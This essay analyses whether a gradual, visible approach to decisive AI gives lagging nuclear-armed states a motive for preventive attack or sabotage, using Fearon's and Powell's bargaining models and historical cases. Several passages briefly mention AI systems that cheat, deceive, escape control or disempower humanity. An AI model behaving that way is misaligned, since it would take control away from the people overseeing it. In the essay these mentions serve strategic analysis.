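# Preventive-war incentives during a long, visible approach to decisive AI

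## Why a gradual approach to powerful AI might lead to war

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects a rival to be stronger later, and a preemptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack. Scholars of war since Thucydides have counted shifts in power among its causes, and since the 2010s writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether AI could produce such a shift between nuclear-armed states. They argue that if AI powerful enough to settle the contest between great powers arrives slowly and in plain view, the state that is behind has time to see it coming and may sabotage or bomb the project while it still can.

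Suppose two states have nuclear weapons and little trust in each other. One, the leader, says that in two years its AI will do most AI research itself. The other, the rival, has its own programme, perhaps a year behind, and its intelligence service believes the leader's claim. Even if the leader only wants cheaper medicines, the rival's government has to consider that in two years the leader's systems might be designing weapons, breaking into networks and improving themselves faster than outsiders can follow. The rival could damage the leader's data centres or corrupt its software now, but later it may be unable to do either and have little left to bargain with.

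### Sudden and gradual takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. They have long disagreed about how long this transition would last. The research group AI Impacts summarises the categories in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

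These categories are hard to apply because nobody has agreed on what would count as the start or end of a takeoff. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using world economic output instead. By his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

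"Slow" is an odd word for a takeoff in which the economy doubles in four years. That takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the normal world rate of about 3 per cent, at which doubling takes a bit over 23 years. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects that the word confuses how smooth the rise is with how soon it comes, and will probably mislead policymakers. "Smooth" and "sharp" would be better terms. A gradual takeoff, then, is one in which capability rises through visible intermediate stages. It may still be over in a few years, which is only moderate on Bostrom's scale.

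Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one. A somewhat worse AGI would affect the world nearly as much as the full version, so it should come first and change a great deal by itself. He grants that nuclear weapons are the biggest historical exception. People who expect a sudden takeoff often reply that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, even though their brains are fairly similar. Others point to a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research builds better AI researchers.

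For the question of war, the important difference between the two camps is the kind of world they expect AGI to arrive in. If takeoff is sudden, AGI arrives in a familiar world, except that one project is about to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano expects AI to have transformed the world before anyone has AGI, in which case every defence ministry would presumably be watching.

### Decisive strategic advantage

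*Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits Bostrom's book with the term for what one project might win, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Bostrom defines it more strongly, as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition covers only what the holder could do, and Bostrom treats whether the holder would do it as a separate question.

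Bostrom ties the chance of such an advantage to the speed of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the first project finishes before the second begins. In one that lasts decades, several projects advance together and none gets far ahead. Takeoffs of intermediate length could go either way. In his example, going from human-level AI to strong superintelligence takes a year, and one project starts six months before the next. Nine of the twelve months are spent reaching what he calls the crossover, the point past which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone working on it from outside. Although the two takeoffs overlap, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

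So progress toward powerful AI can be gradual at first and abrupt at the end. This is awkward for the follower, which may know throughout the long early stage that it is behind.

### Why the gradual path looked safer

Much of the early argument about takeoff concerned misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A gradual path seems to reduce that danger. People can catch and correct systems that cheat or deceive while those systems are still weak, researchers can test their methods on systems that resemble the next ones, and governments have time to make rules. After a sudden takeoff, people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that people could stop a superintelligence set on thwarting them only before it became superintelligent.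 If that is right, how long they have before then matters a lot.

Some influential people have favored a gradual path. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to build the strongest case for one version of this view, in which AGI comes soon but capabilities improve steadily. Its writers associate this version with people at OpenAI, and they found the case for it better than they had expected.

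A gradual approach also seemed likely to let others check whoever was ahead. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano agreed that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In reply to a suggestion that an AI project might steal its way to dominance, he thought it much more likely that others would seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force. He was discussing firms and meant this as an argument against such a takeover, but if the leader were a nuclear-armed state, seizing its assets by force would mean war.

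### Where the worry about attack comes from

Bostrom wrote that governments would probably nationalise any project on their own soil that they thought was close to takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, and might destroy those it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. He also noted that after 1945, while only the United States had the atomic bomb, Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and others advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Their reasoning was also preventive, although they wanted the leading state to strike rather than the one that was behind.

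Writers on AI governance later described the laggard's position as a choice, which they called the rival AI deployment problem. A state has highly convincing evidence, with a probability above 75 per cent, that a competitor will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears for its values or interests if that happens. It can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment on when and for what purposes the AI will be used, or threaten coercion, which might escalate from sanctions to covert sabotage and then to strikes on infrastructure.

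Accepting a loss of position, making an agreement and using coercion are all unattractive options. Great powers have sometimes accepted such a loss, as Britain did when the United States overtook it, but this can't be relied on. An agreement works only if each side believes the other will keep it. Coercion can escalate further than its planners intended. The tentative answer was that an agreement before deployment is the least bad of the three.

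The original version of the dilemma assumed a sudden takeoff by a single system, because that made the tension easier to see. It also assumed that the threatened state knows with high confidence how far its competitor has progressed. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because a sudden takeoff is unlikely to give anyone two years of reliable warning, while a gradual one might well do so. The dilemma therefore applies at least as much to a gradual takeoff as to a sudden one.

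Specialists in international security have since identified risks in both slow and fast development. In Perry World House's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies largely in the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are more likely to miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could be good for strategic stability, which is nearly the reverse of the older advice, written with misalignment in mind. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that the speed of the race is already leading developers to cut corners, and that the result could be catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

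When Bostrom wrote, intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He expected them to look harder once prestigious scientists commonly thought there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was near. In 2026 a rival can learn the general direction of AI development without spies, because laboratories publish targets for automating AI research. Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering, and suggest that this may be an early stage of AI improving itself. They also quote Donald Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, and a 2024 recommendation to the US Congress for a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, assumes that China will monitor American AI development closely.

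### The argument in five premises

The argument concludes only that a rival has a motive to attack, not that it will. It depends on five premises, and a person could accept some and reject others.

1. The leader cannot credibly promise not to exploit its lead. Its present government may be sincere, but a later one might not be, and temptation grows with the lead. Bostrom notes that world conquest by nuclear war would have been appallingly costly even in the years of American monopoly, whereas a state able to disarm everyone else without bloodshed would face a much cheaper choice. Offers to share do not obviously help. At Reykjavík in 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

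2. The power shift is large and fast enough that concessions cannot make up for it. A power shift is a change in how well each side would do if they fought. If it is small, the leader can offer trade, territory or limits on its weapons, and the rival may well be better off taking them. If it is very large, the leader may be able to take back later whatever it gives now. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem: a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. IAPS gives a reason to expect a large shift from AI. A small initial lead could widen quickly once one side automates AI research, and the leader could then use its AI to interfere with everyone else's.

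3. The rival can see it coming. It has to learn of the leader's progress early enough to act and be sure enough of what it has learned to take the risk.

4. The rival believes that the lead will be decisive, or that the AI will escape control. Belief is what moves a government here, whether or not it is correct. The two fears can also stand in for each other. IAPS points out that a misaligned American superintelligence which disempowered both countries would be no better for China than American dominance, so that reassurance about American intentions would leave part of the motive in place. Americans who hold the first belief have drawn a different conclusion from it, which is that the United States must get there before China does.

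5. An attack would set the project back at a bearable cost. "Attack" covers cyberattack and covert sabotage as well as kinetic attack, the physical destruction of facilities by military force. The cost includes whatever the leader does in return, and the leader has nuclear weapons. Mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to deter any state's bid for sole dominance of AI by the threat of sabotage, depends on a version of this premise.

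A sudden takeoff would give a rival a reason to attack but no chance to do so, because the contest would be over before its government had met to discuss it. A gradual takeoff would give the rival time to attack, but it is less clear whether the shift in power would still be big enough to be worth fighting over, since the rival could also use that time to catch up. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over ostensibly harmless activity in a nuclear-armed rival's laboratories. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival's decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself at explosive speed.

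## Preventive war and promises a rising state cannot keep

The claim that a leader in AI cannot credibly promise restraint comes from an older theory of war. Political scientists used that theory to explain why states have fought over armies, railways and reactors that nobody had yet used against them. It includes a formula for when a declining state should attack. With numbers filled in, the formula supports war between nuclear powers less strongly than one might expect from the AI argument.

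### Which attacks are preventive

In *Preventive War*, Jack Levy limits the term to the use of military force against an adverse shift in military power. Japan's 1904 war against Russia is a good example. Russia was finishing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, and Japanese leaders feared what it could do in East Asia once these projects were complete.

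The usual example of a preemptive attack is June 1967, when Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt moved its army into Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked. Who fires first is weak evidence of motive. According to Levy, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would be blamed.

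Sabotage can serve the same purpose as preventive war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010 without starting a war. Levy leaves covert action out of his definition of preventive war and treats it as an alternative, along with building up arms and finding allies. Sabotage may cost far less than war, which matters a great deal in the formula below.

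A state can attack opportunistically without fearing the future. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, after German armies had broken the French front. Mussolini wanted a share of the spoils and had no reason to worry that France was about to grow stronger.

By these definitions, an attack is preventive if a state bombs a data centre because the AI in training there might give its owner dominance in two years. The same bombing would be preemptive if the owner were about to use a finished system to disable the state's missiles. Late in a gradual takeoff, a government might find it hard to tell which situation it was in.

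Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than preventive wars, because most wars have several causes. He can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause.

### Why a bargain should beat a war

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting, so it is strange that they often don't.

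His example is two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, because an even chance at $100 is worth $50 and the fight costs $20. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if side A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs, as shares of the prize, are cA and cB, both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to war.

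An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides can't reach or keep a bargain that avoids it. A state's expectation of gaining from war is not enough, because a bargain could have given it the same gain with less destruction. Expecting a rival to grow stronger is not enough either, because the rival does not want to be attacked while it is weak and could offer concessions now and later to avoid that.

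One reason is private information. If each of the two people is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Talking can't settle the matter because each gains by exaggerating their strength, and a state that reveals how it plans to win may lose its advantage.

Better information does not always make war less likely, however. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. Britain and France made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. By 1939 the British government had become much more certain that he wanted more than it would ever give, and it fought. Learning more about an AI project could likewise make a rival more likely to attack, though how much a rival can learn is a separate question.

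Two states might also go to war because they cannot divide the prize, such as a throne. Fearon thought this rarely explained much, since states can usually add money or other issues to the deal. Powell argued that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. The two states could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots for the prize with the same odds, but the loser could then refuse to accept the result. Sole dominance of AI looks like an indivisible prize, because two states cannot both have it. If Powell is right, a war over it would happen because neither state could trust the other to keep any deal, including a deal to share, rather than because the prize is indivisible.

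The remaining reason is the commitment problem. Fearon illustrates the preemptive case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this extreme have caused many wars, and notes that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks preventive motives have mattered more.

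### When the declining state should fight

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period (a year, say). The rising state makes a demand each period, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p1 now and a higher p2 in every later period. Both states value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). The declining state's cost of war is c, measured in periods of the whole prize.

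The declining state has to foresee the second period, so the analysis starts there. War in that period would be worth (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state. The rising state knows this and demands the most its rival will accept without fighting, which is a share of p2 + c(1 − δ) in every period from then on.

In the first period, the best the rising state can do to prevent an attack is to hand over everything, which is worth 1. The declining state's total from staying at peace is therefore at most

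1 + δ(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − δc.

If it fights immediately, while it still has the better odds, it gets

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c.

It should fight when the second amount is larger than the first. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling leaves the condition in Fearon's article:

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

The left side grows with the shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war. Both states would gain if the rising state could commit to smaller demands in later periods, but when those periods arrive it has no reason to keep its promise.

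The inequality gives a wrong result when δ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The left side is then 0.31 and the right side is 0.01c, which would make war worthwhile at any cost below 31. But holding the whole prize forever is worth only 10, so no state would accept a cost of 31 for a chance of winning it.

The error comes from the later demand, which is 0.9 + 0.1c in this example. Once c is above 1, it comes to more than the whole prize, and the rising state cannot take more than everything. The formula only holds below that point. Above it, the declining state expects to get nothing after the first period, so peace is worth 1 to it and war is worth 5 − c. **War pays if c is below 4, not 31.**

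At a cost of 1,000, which might represent a nuclear war, the declining state should give in, even though it will lose everything. A more patient state would accept a higher cost, but the limit is still only 49 when δ is 0.99. For a war with a cost of 1,000 to be worth fighting, the state would have to value next year at more than 0.9995 times as much as this year.

In Powell's version, war permanently destroys a share d of the prize, which seems closer to what a nuclear war would do. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state fights when D(1 − d) > d, where D is the size of the power shift. In the same example D is 0.4, so the declining state fights only if war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the prize. Even if it had an even chance of winning now and was certain to lose later, the limit would be a third.

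These results depend on c being the cost of war relative to the stakes, as Fearon notes. A government that expects a rival's AI to end its country's independence has more at stake, so the same destruction gives a lower c. But a full nuclear exchange might destroy the country anyway, in which case the higher stakes would give the government little reason to fight.

The expected cost of a limited strike could be below the limit of 4. If destroying some data centres carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a nuclear war that cost 1,000, the expected cost would be 1 plus the cost of any smaller retaliation. This comparison overstates the attacker's gain, because a successful strike would only delay the leader, not secure the whole prize permanently. Still, a government that ruled out war with a nuclear-armed leader could be tempted by an attack it expected to stay limited.

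Powell shows that the same mechanism appears in many settings, including coups and civil wars. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting, so premise 2 matters as much as premise 1. Leaders' inability to make binding promises is a permanent feature of world politics, and it usually doesn't cause war. A shift of the same size that comes in several steps is a separate question.

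### What an AI leader would have to promise

In the model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of control over the price of oil. The United States fought partly to prevent that.

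So to reassure the laggard in an AI race, the leader would have to promise both never to attack and never to use its advantage in later negotiations over trade, borders, alliances or the terms on which others could use its systems. Early concessions would not work either. In the example above, even when the rising state gives up the entire prize in the first period, its rival does better by fighting if c is below 4, because one good period cannot make up for all the later ones.

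States keep many treaties because other states may respond to a violation by imposing sanctions, withdrawing cooperation or joining an opposing alliance. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have to worry about these responses, since by definition it could impose its will on all other states. A treaty signed beforehand would therefore stop constraining it when its rival most needed the protection. A public declaration is weaker still, because it has no other signatories to back it.

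Convincing the rival that the leader means well would not help much. In Fearon's model, the states understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is especially greedy, but the stronger state will still have a reason to ask for more.

Austria-Hungary and Russia were in this position before 1914. Russian leaders might have gained by promising to be less aggressive in the Balkans, which could have removed a reason for Austria and Germany to attack. Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once stronger, Russia would have pursued a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. He does not claim that this problem alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

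Unlike Russia, an AI leader would also be responsible for a system it might not control. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems, and argues that rapid gains in AI capability would make bargains between them hard to keep.

In Fearon's model, either state can solve this commitment problem. The rising state can limit or give away some of the source of its new strength, as European powers did when they let others make compensating gains in territory. For AI, this would mean sharing the technology or slowing down, though the other side might not be able to verify this. The declining state can solve the problem if it can bind itself to fight later rather than yield, because it would then keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack now. A secure second-strike capability partly achieves this, though a threat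 to use it over, say, a trade dispute would be hard to believe. If AI let the rising state disarm its rival, the declining state would lose even this partial protection.

### Why leaders often hold back

Bismarck said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death", and states often let a rival grow stronger without attacking it. Besides Britain's acceptance of American power, Levy's examples include the United States deciding not to use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from getting the bomb. Britain held off attacking Germany in the mid-1930s, partly because it expected Germany's gains to be temporary.

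Leaders have political reasons to avoid preventive war. A leader who starts one faces its losses immediately, while the harm from waiting usually falls on a successor. This may deter elected leaders most, since they are more likely than autocrats to lose office after a defeat, although Levy thinks it goes too far to claim democracies never fight preventive wars. A strike may also not be worth the risk if the other side can rebuild within a few years.

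Some pressures, however, make preventive war more likely. Levy cites evidence that people take more risks when they are facing losses, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have. He gives Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example of a desperate gamble by a state that expected to decline. He also reports Dale Copeland's argument in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that preventive war is more dangerous when there are several great powers, because it weakens the attacker as well as its rival and other powers can take advantage. When two states are far ahead of the rest, they have less to fear from the others. The United States and China would be closer to this second situation if they were far ahead of everyone else in AI and military power.

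The record of restraint is consistent with Fearon's model, in which a state should hold back whenever war costs too much or the shift in power is too small. But nobody can measure the cost of war in advance, and it is easy to conclude afterwards that the cost must have been high. The model is therefore better at identifying the conditions under which an attack would make sense than at predicting one. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply a broader set of variables to three AGI scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

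The model also treats each state as a single person weighing costs and benefits, which no government is. Fearon concedes in his first footnote that leaders may start wars because they enjoy the gains while their populations bear the costs, and he thinks this is very important in practice. For such leaders, c is smaller than for the country. Powell describes another case, in which factions inside a state cannot trust each other to divide what the state has, and their quarrel leads to a foreign war that a unified state would have avoided.

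AI makes the assumption more doubtful on the leader's side too. If private companies are building the systems, a government that promised restraint would have to make them keep the promise, and some might have strong reasons to break it. The rival would have to judge the companies' intentions as well as the government's, and it could not be sure which would be in charge once the systems were finished.

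## Whether a slower shift in power makes attack more or less likely

A state whose chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 next year has one year to make concessions that keep its rival from attacking. If the same rise takes ten years, it can make concessions every year, and each one only has to make up for the power it will gain that year. So premise 2, that the shift in power is too large and too fast for concessions to make up for it, might be false in a gradual takeoff.

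Whether a slower shift in power makes attack more or less likely depends on what is gradual. People who call an AI takeoff slow may be referring to its duration, or to how much outsiders can learn along the way. They may also mean that capability rises smoothly, so that each system is a little better than the last at research or coding, or that power rises smoothly, so that each system slightly improves its owner's chances in a war. A takeoff can be slow in one of these senses but not in others. A project might improve steadily for ten years in secret, or for two years in public, and a steady rise in capability might leave the military balance unchanged for years and then overturn it in a few months.

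### The same rise over more years

Take Fearon's model again, in which the rising state makes a demand each year and both states value next year at δ = 0.9 of this one. Suppose, as Powell does, that war permanently destroys a share d of the prize. If the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is p, it can expect a total of (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ). If it stays at peace, it gets at most the whole prize this year. After that it gets only what it could have won by fighting next year, because the rising state won't give it more than it has to. If the rival's chance goes up by s over the year, the declining state should fight when

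(1 − d)[(1 − p)(1 − δ) + δs] > 1 − δ.

This condition includes the rise over the coming year, not the total rise. The table shows what happens when a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 is spread over more years in equal steps. The last column changes one assumption. The declining state makes the offers, as in Powell's model, so it keeps everything the two states save by not fighting.

| Years the rise takes | War pays if it destroys less than this share (rising state sets the terms) | War pays if it destroys less than this share (declining state sets the terms) |
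|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 41% | 14% |
| 5 | 18% | 4% |
| 10 | No war pays | No war pays |

An AI leader close to dominance would probably set the terms, so the middle column seems the better guide. In either column, the motive to attack shrinks as the leader's rise slows, and it disappears when the rise takes ten years, even for a war that destroys nothing.

The first few extra years do less to discourage attack if the cost of war is a one-off, as Fearon assumes. War is then worthwhile up to a cost of 4 years' worth of the whole prize when the rise takes anywhere from one to four years. The limit stays there because, after a single year of decline, a state facing a cost near 4 has little or nothing left to threaten its rival with, so it can expect almost nothing from then on. The limit falls to 2.2 when the rise takes five years, and no war is worthwhile when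 it takes ten.

A takeoff that AI researchers call slow could easily be fast enough to give the declining state a reason to attack. If war would destroy a third of the prize and the rising state sets the terms, the declining state gains by attacking when the rise takes three years but not when it takes four. Christiano's slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years, is about that quick, though nobody knows how growth in output would affect each side's chances in a war.

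The result also depends heavily on patience. If both states value next year at 0.98 of this year rather than 0.9, the ten-year rise, which gave no motive before, now gives the declining state a reason to attack if war would destroy less than 59 per cent of the prize. That threshold falls to 19 per cent if the declining state makes the offers. A government that thinks its country's independence is at stake may well be that patient. Krainin (2015) reached a similar conclusion more generally, that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay.

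A long approach can also lead to war by being expensive. Powell shows that, even without a rapid shift in power, a state that could deter its rival indefinitely may prefer to fight if deterrence costs enough each year. In his simplest case, with very patient states, at least one of them prefers war whenever the share of resources war would destroy is smaller than the share the two spend on guarding against each other. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment it could choose. Two states that together spent a tenth of their resources every year on an AI race and on protecting themselves from each other would have this motive only for a war that destroyed less than a tenth, which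 rules out a nuclear war but perhaps not a campaign of sabotage.

History offers some support for the idea that states tolerate slow shifts in power. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, points out that the Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s, yet the United States never considered either country a security threat. Both were allies with American troops on their soil, so war was unlikely anyway. The contrast with Iran is more useful. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but it could have transformed the relationship by deciding to build a bomb. On this view, the shifts large enough to cause war come from decisions rather than growth. AI capabilities could grow as gradually as Japan's economy did, and a government could still decide one year to turn them into weapons.

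### When capability rises smoothly and power does not

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, any one of which could destroy its enemy's largest cities. The enemy has an AI system that can find and sink each submarine with some probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 0.5, the chance of sinking all ten is about one in a thousand. At 0.7 it is still under 3 per cent, but it rises to 11 per cent at 0.8, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99. Even if the system improves at a steady rate, nearly all of the change in the military balance comes at the end, because a first strike that leaves one submarine is almost as bad for the attacker as one that leaves five. It may never be possible to find submarines that well, and the assumption of independence favours the attacker. But the same pattern should appear wherever an attack has to succeed almost completely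 to be worth trying.

AI capability could also jump while military power shifts slowly. A laboratory might make a sudden breakthrough but need years to build, test and deploy anything that would matter in a war. This could be worse for stability than a jump in both, since the rival would know what was coming and still have time to act.

To see how a threshold affects the motive for attack, suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.5, but each year there is a probability h that it jumps permanently to 0.9. The prize is worth 1 a year, war destroys a third of it, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and the rising state sets the terms. Fighting now is worth 3.33 to the declining state. Peace gives it at most 1 this year, plus 0.9 times the value of its position next year, which is 3.33 if the jump hasn't happened and 0.67 if it has. Peace is therefore worth at most 4 − 2.4h on average,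 so the declining state does better by attacking once h exceeds about 28 per cent.

The declining state cares only about the expected rise, so in the model a 28 per cent chance of a jump of 0.4 is equivalent to a certain rise of 0.11. The difference is in the timing. A smooth rise of 0.4 over ten years never produces a yearly rise that large. An approach to a threshold can last just as long, with very little motive for most of it, and then produce a strong one as the date gets close. (If the declining state made the offers, a war this destructive would not pay even if the jump were certain.)

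Suppose a rival's intelligence service puts the probability of a jump at 5 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth. The rival should wait three years and attack at the start of the fourth, although by then there is about a one in three chance that the jump has already happened and it is too late. The rival can use the wait to prepare. If two years of work on sabotage cut the expected destruction from a third of the prize to a tenth, it would attack once the yearly probability of a jump passed 17 per cent, which is a year earlier. The leader can use the same years to protect its data centres, which would raise that threshold.

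*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) generalizes the condition for war to cover shifts in power that happen by chance. The closest match to the AI case is a model of the spread of weapons in *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012). In that model, each state has some chance in every period of acquiring a new military technology, and war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and durable. Because states act on what they expect, they sometimes attack to prevent a shift that would not have happened, and sometimes wait and are overtaken.

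Bas and Coe's main example of waiting is Harry Truman. In June 1946 he wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. He never attacked, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Other accounts attribute his restraint to moral qualms or to a country that wasn't ready for war. Bas and Coe think he waited partly because the Americans expected the Soviet programme to take much longer, though they claim only "some evidence" for this. If they are right, Truman's estimate of h was too low.

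*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that claims like this are difficult to test on many cases because they depend on how leaders expected power to change, which measures of observed power don't capture.

Another of their cases is the Musket Wars among Maori tribes in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Tribes got firearms when European ships landed nearby, which nobody could predict. At first, tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them before those tribes could get muskets too. So the side that is ahead can have a preventive motive, and Burdette and Demelash also think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

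A later model, in Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), is closer still to AI. One state can invest in a nuclear programme while the other imperfectly observes its progress. If they have no agreement, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent, and then attacks. Chance and the observer's incomplete information lead to surprise acquisitions, crises over suspected progress and perhaps mistaken wars. If a long and partly visible approach to decisive AI went the same way, years without an attack would not be evidence that restraint would last. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise links the fear of being subjugated to the point when one great power thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence.

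The follower's incentive to attack also depends on how long the leader's advantage would last. If the follower has a 20 per cent chance each year of catching up and restoring the old balance, and the example is otherwise unchanged, war is better for it than waiting only if h is above 62 per cent. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, waiting is better whatever the value of h. A gradual takeoff makes catching up more plausible, because several projects may be close behind the first. Being close behind doesn't help, though, if the leader can use its advantage to stop those projects, as a decisive strategic advantage would allow.

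Powell discusses a 1996 model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The two never fight as long as each small concession shifts power only a little. Bargaining can break down if one concession, even a small one such as a mountain pass, shifts power suddenly. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell thinks this result depends on how the model counts the costs of war. He shows that if war permanently destroys a share d of the prize, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause war. That threshold is 0.11 for a war that destroys a tenth of the prize and 0.5 for one that destroys a third.

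A rival may tolerate one larger training run after another because each harms it much less than a war would. If it knew which run would be the tipping point, it could fight over that one. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that the tipping point is hard to detect and that this gives rivals a reason to act early. That follows only if they already think each run is fairly likely to be the tipping point. Uncertainty about the date also spreads the probability over more years, which lowers h in any one year of the model.

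### The case for moving faster

The argument so far assumes that the declining state knows its rival's present strength and the odds of a jump. In "Racing Toward Clarity", an essay in the Perry World House collection that RAND published in 2025, Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty about such things as the main danger. She places this danger in what she calls the pre-AGI zone, where governments are profoundly uncertain about each other's capabilities, intentions and red lines. The longer this period lasts, she argues, the greater the risk of miscalculation.

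She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself frightens another that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Striking before the gap widens may then look rational. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AI to be harder to judge than nuclear weapons were, because there are no missiles to count, progress takes place in datasets, code and private computing clusters, and companies whose aims may differ from their governments' do much of the most advanced work.

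Kreps also thinks AGI would help once it arrived. It could simulate how a blockade or a set of sanctions would play out and how the other side would interpret it, so that both governments started from roughly the same forecast. She expects governments and companies, rather than the United Nations, to build and run these systems and to agree on how to test them and on a format for reporting results.

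The simplest argument for a faster shift is that a shorter dangerous period offers fewer occasions for disaster. If each year of uncertainty about relative strength carried, say, a 3 per cent risk of war by miscalculation, the total risk would be 14 per cent over five years and 46 per cent over twenty. The calculations above omit this real drawback of a slower shift because they assume each state knows how strong the other is.

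But compressing the approach also makes the yearly shift in power larger. In the table above, a rise over ten years gives no motive for war, while the same rise over three years gives a strong one. Kreps's remedy therefore reduces one risk but increases the other, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the approach would otherwise take. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its properties may come sooner. If so, cutting twenty years to ten would halve the period of ambiguity and leave the rise slow enough to bargain over, at least for states that discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

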